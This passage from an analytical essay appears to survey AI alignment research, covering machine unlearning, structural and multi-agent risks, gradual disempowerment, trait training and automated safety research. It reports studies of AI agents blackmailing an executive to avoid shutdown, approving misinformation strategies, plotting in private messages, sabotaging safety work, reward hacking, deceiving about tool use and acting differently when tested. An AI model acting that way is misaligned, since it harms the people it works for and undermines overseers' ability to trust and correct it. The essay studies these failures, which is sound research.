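For language models, developers therefore use approximations that come with no guarantee. One reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in F less likely. Too much of this ruins the model, so developers usually continue ordinary training on other text at the same time. A gentler version treats the text in F as an answer that raters have rejected, and makes smaller adjustments as the text becomes unlikely. Other methods scramble the model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

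To measure how close such methods come to retraining, researchers need a model that never saw the data. Maini, Feng and colleagues arranged this in 2024 with TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors who appear nowhere else. They fine-tuned one model on questions and answers about all the authors, and another on the same material with some authors left out. They then used unlearning methods to remove those authors from the first model and compared it with the second. None of the methods they tried was effective.

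MUSE, which Shi, Lee and colleagues published the same year, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word recall, but only one avoided revealing that the text had been in the training data. Part of the problem is that a method can suppress a passage too strongly. If the model assigns the passage a much lower probability than a model never trained on it would, an observer can infer that somebody tried to remove it. The methods also tended to make the models worse in general, and they worked poorly on large amounts of text or successive removal requests.

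Knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded unlearned models' weights to fewer digits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods that aimed to keep the models useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding largely erased the change. In another 2024 study, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that were not in the retraining data. Both results suggest that these methods mostly teach a model not to express what it knows, much as refusal training does.

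That may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and only wants its chatbot to stop reciting song lyrics, but not for someone with a legal right to removal, or for an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. Regulators have sometimes chosen a cruder remedy that doesn't depend on unlearning. Jones describes a 2022 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy data from a children's weight-loss app and any models built from it, and a similar order against the photo app Everalbum. Destroying a small company's model is a manageable penalty, but a leading model contains traces of work by millions of people, most of whom have not asked for anything. A court would have to weigh destroying that model against a single novelist's claim.

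## Harm produced by many systems together

Destroying or correcting a model helps when that model caused the harm, but some harms have no single cause. Shah and colleagues set aside these structural risks. A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safeguards would not have prevented it.

The idea predates the test and appears in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which objected that discussions of accidents and misuse cover only the last step before a harm. One of its examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one disputed account, helped bring about the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. The paper compares such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful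 to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Another of their examples is harder to classify. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Leaving the brake on would have prevented this death, so the crash fails the test for a structural risk. But the same pressures could lead engineers at other companies to take similar shortcuts, and greater care by one team would barely change the chance of such a crash somewhere. The test therefore suits patterns of harm better than single events.

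### Ten firms with faithful agents

Suppose ten firms need permits from the same public office, and each has an AI agent that serves it faithfully. An agent can send the office hundreds of extra applications. This gets its owner additional permits worth $5,000, but the backlog costs each of the ten firms, including the owner, $1,000. Each agent therefore gains its owner $4,000 by sending the extra applications, whatever the other agents do.

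| Other firms whose agents act | Owner's result if its agent acts | Owner's result if its agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 |

If all ten act, each firm ends at 5 − 10 = −5, instead of the 0 it would have had if none had acted. Retraining one agent to hold back would lower its owner's result from −5 to −9 and raise each of the other nine firms' results from −5 to −4. The firms' combined loss would fall only from 50 to 45. Unlike the shops whose pricing agents raised prices together, these firms are worse off, so an agent can serve its principal faithfully and still help make every principal poorer.

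More capable agents might foresee this and propose a pact, which wouldn't have to include every firm. If six firms held back while four carried on, each of the six would end at −4, which is better than the −5 they would get without a pact. But the four outsiders would end at +1, and any member could still gain 4 by breaking the pact. The firms would need some way to detect and punish cheating, and aligning each agent more closely with its owner doesn't provide that.

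The number of suppliers also matters. If all ten agents run on one company's model, that company can end the flood by training the model to refuse, so the harm is no longer structural in the strict sense. But each firm would then have a reason to switch to a model that refuses less, so this remedy works only if no such model is available.

### Alignment with the operator and with everyone affected

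In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. The ten agents in the permit example have direct alignment but lack social alignment, because each gains its owner 4 and imposes an externality of 9 on the other firms.

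In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he instead carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. The program and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which failure had occurred from the program alone.

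A system can be socially aligned and still harm some people. A company with a better product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies allow this because the customers benefit. If the ten agents had been cutting prices instead of flooding an office, the firms could have suffered the same losses and everyone else might have benefited.

### Evidence from teams of agents

The permit example is invented, but *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how real agents behave in groups. It compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Team members had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards one goal.

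In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal for a client, in a scenario based on a case where US federal agencies had taken action against a company. One client wanted to increase a regional bank's profits, a problem Countrywide Financial had tackled with discriminatory lending that led to a $335 million settlement. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

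The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1. A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. On average, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics.

People who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated 74 of the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The automated grader gave 0.42 and 0.85, so its scores may overstate the gap somewhat. Refusals received perfect ethics scores, and single agents refused more often, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers left refusals out.

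The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Managers divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical concerns that were not in their instructions. Agents that raised concerns often had no effect because the others stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced strategy but approved this one anyway.

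The researchers then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Changing the model nearly closed the gap in two settings but did not change it in the third. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. The study is evidence that teams of models can behave worse than their members, but it is weaker evidence that teams of current models do, because all the models it tested are now old.

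The agents in each team also shared a goal, so the study does not test what happens when agents serve rival owners. Großmann's caution about such experiments applies here too, since the agents may not have been perfectly aligned beforehand. In another study he cites, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a common goal used private messages to pursue conflicting ones, though they did not always act on their plans. Perfectly aligned agents might not have approved the misinformation strategy or plotted in private. The permit example avoids this doubt by assuming that each agent is perfectly aligned with its owner, but it can't show how often such situations arise.

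### A program that learns from its own decisions

Großmann's policing example comes from Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They represent a police force as an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to past crime records.
2. Each day the program draws a ball, sends the only officer to that area, and puts the ball back.
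3. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the starting records, so the program never learns that the areas are alike. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the program ends up sending the officer only to the second. In a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, California, the program eventually sent all the police to an area that should have received 56.7% of them. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

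The researchers also found a remedy. Suppose a share *a* of visits goes to area A, and the chances of finding a crime are λA and λB. New records then arrive in the ratio aλA to (1 − a)λB, which exaggerates crime wherever the police already go. The program can correct this by keeping each record from A with probability 1 − a and each record from B with probability a. The ratio becomes

a(1 − a)λA : a(1 − a)λB = λA : λB

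For example, if 90% of visits go to A, the program discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this filter brought the predictions close to the correct shares.

The feedback loop is therefore a weaker example of structural risk than it first appears, since one change to one system's inputs can stop it. It still supports critics of the alignment frame, because the remedy corrects a statistical error without changing the program's goals or the officers' motives. But the remedy relies on the assumption that recorded crime matches real crime wherever police go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that it doesn't. If officers record minor offences in one area and overlook them in another, the filter will preserve that bias.

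### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument about structural risk concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize power:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
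2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
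6. If these systems drift far enough together, people could become unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

Taxation shows how the second and third steps work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it relies on taxes from AI companies instead, it needs its citizens less, like some governments with large oil revenues. It could give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving an economic problem creates a political one.

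Competition drives the process. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. As with the ten firms, each AI system can do what its principal asks while the overall result gets worse. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to societies, so they would call this an alignment failure, but one that better training of individual AI systems could not fix.

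Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations can also change events, as when a rumour about a bank causes the withdrawals that ruin it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that strikes lose their force once machines can do the work and that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow. But their argument describes a late stage, and people may resist earlier, while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it is hardly reassuring, since the alternative includes major social conflict.

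Several AI safety researchers have made a stronger objection in online discussions. They argue that if everyone had an AI that served them faithfully and worked as well as any other, these AIs would warn people about the drift and help them prevent it. Shareholders would still own the companies and could decide how to use the profits. On this view, a few people gaining too much power is more likely than everyone losing it.

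This objection is partly persuasive. Faithful advisers would make it harder for societies to drift into disaster without noticing, and could make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. But warnings would not change the incentives, since each of the ten owners could understand the situation perfectly and still gain 4 by acting. Someone with no savings, whose work nobody needs, would also have little to bargain with, even with an excellent adviser. The objection therefore makes total disempowerment less plausible but does not remove the danger of concentrated power.

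### Aligning the group

If aligning each agent isn't enough, developers could try to align the group, which is called collective alignment. This would work for the ten firms, because the agents would hold back and each firm would end at 0 instead of −5. But if several shops' pricing agents served the shops as a group, they would be a cartel. So the group they serve has to include the customers too, and perhaps people in other countries.

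Großmann concludes that collective alignment "shifts rather than eliminates" the problem, which reappears whenever an aligned group deals with outsiders. That is right, but each wider group includes more of the people who might be harmed, and the group could in principle widen until it includes everyone.

The difficulty then is reconciling people's preferences. Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century that among three voters, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual preferences, except letting one person decide, avoids such difficulties in general. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect preferences that people broadly share, such as that saving lives is good. They expect larger groups to agree on less, so aligning a system with all of humanity would settle relatively few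 of its choices.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) accepts this and treats alignment itself as a governance problem. Misalignment can come from badly specified objectives, missing information, or conflict among the people a system affects. Institutions therefore have to keep judging whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". This makes the alignment frame wide enough to cover the ten firms, but they would still need a rule about applications and someone to enforce it, whether or not anyone called that alignment work.

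### Changing the incentives

Taxes are the standard economic remedy for externalities. In the permit example, any charge above 4 would stop firms from sending the extra applications. A charge of 9, the harm to the other nine firms, would still allow them when the extra permits were worth more than the total harm of 10. A firm that valued the permits at 12 would gain 2 after paying the charge and bearing its own share of the harm, which is 1. A ban would block even these applications. Governments already tax pollution on this principle, but the AI taxes Korinek and Balwit discuss, such as those on tracking people or on excessive automation, are proposals. Such taxes may also drive business abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI will need international coordination for this sort of reason.

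Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Courts and regulators routinely use it against companies, as the Countrywide settlement illustrates, and existing law still applies when a company acts through an AI system. Liability works less well when each victim loses only a little and can't tell whose agent caused which part of a delay. Korinek and Balwit suggest also imposing some rules directly on AI systems. For example, a rule against biased lending may be easier to enforce against one algorithm than against hundreds of loan officers.

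Charges and lawsuits both depend on knowing who is behind an agent, since one firm could otherwise run a hundred agents under a hundred names. Großmann wants the people who deploy agents, or give them resources, to remain identifiable and accountable, but he states this as a principle and doesn't describe a working scheme. Strict identification would also make it harder to comment anonymously on matters such as a local employer's plans.

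Researchers have begun to test agents together, though *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that most safety work still concerns single systems. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of their consultancy and found that the gap in ethics did not depend strongly on the arrangement. A developer can test its own agents this way, but the ten firms' agents might come from several competing developers. Großmann also mentions a proposal to test whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop agents from overusing shared computing power. Korinek and Balwit would require pre-deployment impact assessments for some AI projects, modelled on those that governments already require for highways and airports.

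METR also keeps a list of agent incidents, the OECD has an incident database, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment. But METR's list covers agents that act against their users' intentions, so the ten agents would not appear on it. The permit office would notice the harm first and would need somewhere to report it. For slower changes, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

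Institutions can also prepare for large numbers of submissions that take little effort to produce. Großmann recommends that developers and public bodies work together directly if agents begin to overwhelm an office. A permit office could make the first application free and charge more for each further one, which would stop mass applications without affecting most applicants. Public consultations are harder to protect. Charging for comments would exclude people who can't afford it, and a filter for similar letters might discard those of a thousand residents who had all asked an AI for help with the same complaint.

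## Whether alignment training solves the other problems too

Fees, filters and licences work regardless of a model's character, but perhaps few of them would be necessary if its character were good enough. A decent and sensible human assistant doesn't need separate rules to refuse to help with a bomb, keep a patient's illness private, and ignore a stranger's letter asking for the employer's bank details. If training can produce a model like that, alignment covers far more of these problems than the critics acknowledge.

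This objection consists of two claims. The first is that training a model to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in others, which researchers tested directly in 2026. The second is that good behaviour by models would be enough to solve the remaining problems. Experiments on models can't settle this second claim.

### Training for beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of the first claim. The researchers defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. A language model then wrote difficult conversations that combined these traits with 12 subject areas, such as medicine, law and engineering. For example, a user might need help with a risky firmware update,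 and a good answer would suggest doing it in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward responses that met them.

The team then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning data, and the other received the same data with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. The team compared them on 53 evaluations built independently of the training set, covering areas such as deception, harmful requests, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by rigging the tests that code has to pass).

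The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53, and its average advantage across all of them was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were 3 of the declines. The model also did at least as well on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

A second experiment used only conversations about health for the training. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On impossible programming tasks, which test whether a model cheats, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. Training that taught only local habits, such as recommending a doctor, should not have affected programming. The team also ran the reverse experiment, leaving out all conversations about health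 and science, and that model improved on tests of health advice.

In the most informative comparison for the argument about alignment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas trait training improved seven. Rewarding helpfulness is closer than rewarding the traits to intent alignment with the user. Training a model to do what its user wants therefore seems to improve its other behaviour little, while training it in broader values improves it a good deal. This supports people who define alignment by good principles much more than those who define it by what the principal wants.

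### How large the improvement is

Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. The 1.2-point increase in everyday conversations is a noticeable drawback, since Anthropic's classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of real requests, though the two companies measured refusals differently.

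To separate the effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on 20 tests, counting only the questions both had answered. The trait-trained model still scored 11 points higher on average. However, seven of those tests measured traits it had practised in training. Without them, its average advantage is about 6 points, and the advantage almost disappears on the tests of scheming and of deception in a model's written reasoning.

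Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers partly addressed this by including 16 evaluations that used data from real use of the company's products, processed to protect privacy. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. So the improvement probably extends to ordinary use, though artificial tests would overstate its size.

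Misbehaviour can also remain common after a large improvement. In one test designed to provoke deception about tool use, the rate fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. The paper names several evaluations of misuse but none of privacy or rights over training data, so the study provides no direct evidence about those two.

### Hostile prompts and harmful retraining

A good disposition is more useful if outsiders can't easily change it. Before a conversation, the OpenAI team instructed each model to act as a bad medical adviser who gives misleading guidance and sounds too certain. On five health and mental health tests, the baseline's average score fell about 64%, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell about 26%, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

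The trait-trained model still did worse under the hostile prompt than the baseline did without one. The prompts were also fixed, while real attackers adapt to their target. A bad adviser is easy to recognise, unlike an email that falsely claims approval for a refund. Limits on an agent's powers therefore remain useful.

The researchers also retrained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how much scores fell afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

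| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour than in the baseline model. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the baseline had gone through no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of such training might have had the same effect.

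For open-weight models, the first two rows matter most. Someone who downloads a model for a particular harmful task may not care whether it stays honest about everything else.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic found that the content of alignment training strongly affects how well it generalizes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which a model acting as an agent does something seriously unethical to reach its goal. In one fictional scenario, the agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

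The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour across three such scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

A dataset of 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the largest set of temptations, did equally well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI never has to act. The result depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

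Training on close copies of the test also did not improve results on separate, broader audits. A developer who relied on it could remove the warning sign but leave most of the problem in place. The model trained on advice did best in the broader audit.

The blackmail scenario is good evidence that some privacy failures and alignment failures share a cause. Kyle is not the agent's principal, and the agent is about to use his secret against him. Although the model had not been trained on this scenario, its reasoning after the advice training included Kyle's privacy as one reason to reject blackmail.

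The same research also shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to Claude 4's safety training data, nearly all of which was ordinary chats. That had been enough for chatbots but not for agents with tools. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

Nearly seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, which came after simpler methods had failed. But developers can't assume that training has worked in situations they haven't tested.

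### Whether alignment is one thing

If a single disposition produced good behaviour, a model that did well on one alignment evaluation should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.107. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one evaluation will beat it on a second about 54% of the time.

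The team reads this as evidence of shared tendencies, because it is more than chance would produce. When they shuffled the scores, 95% of the average correlations fell between −0.019 and 0.029. A single underlying factor also accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, against at most about 21% in the shuffled data. But the relationship is weak and partly reflects general ability. After the team adjusted for each model's ability, the average correlation fell to 0.063. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

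One kind of training can improve scores on many tests even when those scores barely correlate across models. Exercise can make people both faster and stronger, although the fastest people are not always the strongest. Models differ in many ways at once, and these differences can hide a shared cause that a controlled experiment reveals. The weak correlations are therefore consistent with the training results, but they do mean that a good honesty score is a poor substitute for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests.

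Improving one kind of alignment can also make another worse. Großmann cites Jha and colleagues (2026) for this result. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an earlier example. It measured how training on human preferences affected five aspects of behaviour in four open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The training data was a public collection of choices people had made between answers with helpfulness and harmlessness in mind. The table shows the average relative changes.

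| Aspect | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising that 983 described acts are wrong | Improved by 31% |
| Toxicity | Completing sentences without offensive content | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Answering 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Keeping a secret after the user asks for it | Leaks rose by 12% |

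Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more likely to agree with users and follow their most recent request. That would explain both the stereotypes and the leaks. But the privacy test is rather artificial, because the same user supplies the secret, asks the model to protect it, and then asks for it back.

These were small models that are now old, and the results don't describe current products. Later research suggests the problem was what the training rewarded, not the use of ratings or rewards as such. OpenAI's reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gains, while a better reward worked well on the same conversations. PrivacyAlign made small agents more discreet by having people judge disclosures directly.

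Developers can also train against particular failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods reduced each failure and also worked on a test the agents had not trained for. Compliance with jailbreaks is a misuse problem, so this is further evidence that alignment training helps with misuse. But each agent worked on one failure at a time, and we would not expect such targeted work to be necessary if good values in general were enough.

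### How data can change a model's character

Alignment also depends on training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it misbehave in ways unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It also appeared in OpenAI's medical experiment, where models that had learned to give bad health advice did worse on questions about alignment.

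Jagadeesh and colleagues describe several follow-up studies. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made models misbehave across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice weakened patterns linked to explaining and assisting, and that restoring them improved behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in settings where cheating earned rewards. The models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the time they learned to cheat.

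One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and later training selects one of them. If the training examples contain code full of security holes, a careless or malicious author fits them better than a conscientious one, and the model may adopt that author's other habits as well. The theory also helps to explain why Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to misbehave during training made it less likely to misbehave later, without the instruction. Presumably the instruction accounts for the bad examples, so they reveal less about the model's character.

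Emergent misalignment gives developers another reason to know where their data come from. A company that trains a model on purchased code without checking it may get a model that is less honest as well as worse at programming. In this case a data integrity problem causes an alignment problem, and the most direct remedy is to check the data.

Texts about AI may influence a model's character too. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that science fiction had shaped Claude's expectations of how an AI behaves. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

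In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a similar stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave. Two models given identical post-training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their midtraining documents discussed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI, taken from work by Tice and colleagues, made it behave worse in situations that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On realistic tests of chats and agents, training on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made little difference.

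The results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's later training was for reasoning, and the companies also used different models and texts. The studies show that training a model on texts about AI can affect its behaviour, but whether the effect lasts seems to depend on the rest of its training.

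### What a better character cannot supply

These experiments are evidence that alignment, misuse and privacy are related. Training in one area can improve or damage behaviour in another, and a model with better values will refuse more harmful requests and probably expose fewer secrets. Critics therefore overstate their case when they cite every leak or harmful answer as something alignment leaves out.

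But a disposition can only affect what a model does, and only when the model has the information it needs. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later turns out to use a closely related interaction, the same work could help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. Better values would not have helped the model foresee this, because the relevant fact was unknown at the time.

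Improving a model's character doesn't give its developer permission to use data either. Training a model on conversations that reward fairness might lead it to agree that novelists deserve payment, but it would not compensate the novelist whose pirated book the company had already used. Measuring alignment can also raise questions about permission. OpenAI's most realistic evaluations relied on data from people using its products, and a good score does not establish that those people had agreed to this use.

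Discretion also does not guarantee privacy. A test of discretion measures how often a model leaks information in the situations tested. Retraining a model on other data can make it less discreet, but cannot remove the protection that differential privacy gave the original records. VaultGemma shows how much performance a model can lose in exchange for that guarantee. Many developers may reasonably prefer a discreet model that is more useful, but they should not tell patients that it offers the same protection.

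People outside the transaction also need a remedy when training fails. If an agent revealed Kyle's affair, he would want someone to take the message down, find out how it happened and perhaps pay him compensation. A well-behaved model might apologise and help trace the recipients, but it has no money and can't be sued. Kyle would need a legally responsible company and enough evidence of what the agent did to prove his claim.

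## Whether research and policy should be organised around alignment

A frame can leave problems out and still be the best guide to what to do first. A cancer institute doesn't treat broken legs, but its narrow purpose helps it choose staff and experiments. A health ministry would be making a serious mistake if it ran every hospital that way. Similarly, alignment might suit a research team but not a funder, an AI company or a parliament, which also have to think about people like Kyle.

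### The case for putting alignment first

A narrow problem is easier to work on because researchers can share tests, compare results and notice when a method has failed. A new doctoral student can design an experiment to stop a model from outputting statements it internally represents as false, but would not know which experiment to run to "reduce the harm from AI". This is a good argument for having alignment specialists, but it applies equally to other narrow problems, such as achieving differential privacy, which has a far more exact definition than alignment.

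Supporters of alignment also point out that its failure could be irreversible. A company whose database leaks can compensate people and repair the database, but a system powerful enough to take control could prevent its makers from correcting it. They would therefore have to get alignment right without first learning from a serious failure. This is roughly why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes as calling extinction "a live possibility", wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

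Suppose that a repairable problem does 1 unit of harm a year until someone fixes it, and that an AI takeover would do 10,000 units. A 1% chance of takeover then has an expected harm of 100 units, as much as the repairable problem would do if left unfixed for a century. This conclusion depends on the 1%, which is invented, and people who think the probability is much lower will reasonably set different priorities.

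However, other failures could be irreversible too. A criminal might use an obedient model to release a deadly pathogen, or a small group might use aligned systems to seize power permanently. The argument therefore supports giving priority to irreversible harms, and alignment prevents only some of these. The institute's own remedy is also political. An alignment laboratory can't stop its rivals from building AI, but governments might be able to.

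The third argument is that aligned AI could help solve the other problems. If people could trust AI systems to do research, those systems might make faster progress than people on robustness, privacy and even the design of institutions. A year spent on alignment now could then save many years of work on other problems. This would work only if AI is good at the research, people can tell whether the results are right, and more research would solve the other problems.

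### How well AI does safety research

There is now good evidence that AI can do some of this research. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave to their automated researchers included jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy violations and social bias, so the results bear on several of the problems that critics say alignment neglects. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

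share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve any one of them, which discouraged agents from improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

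For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. A full run by five agents cost at most about $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour per agent and not counting the training hardware, compared with $1,200 for one eight-hour human idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

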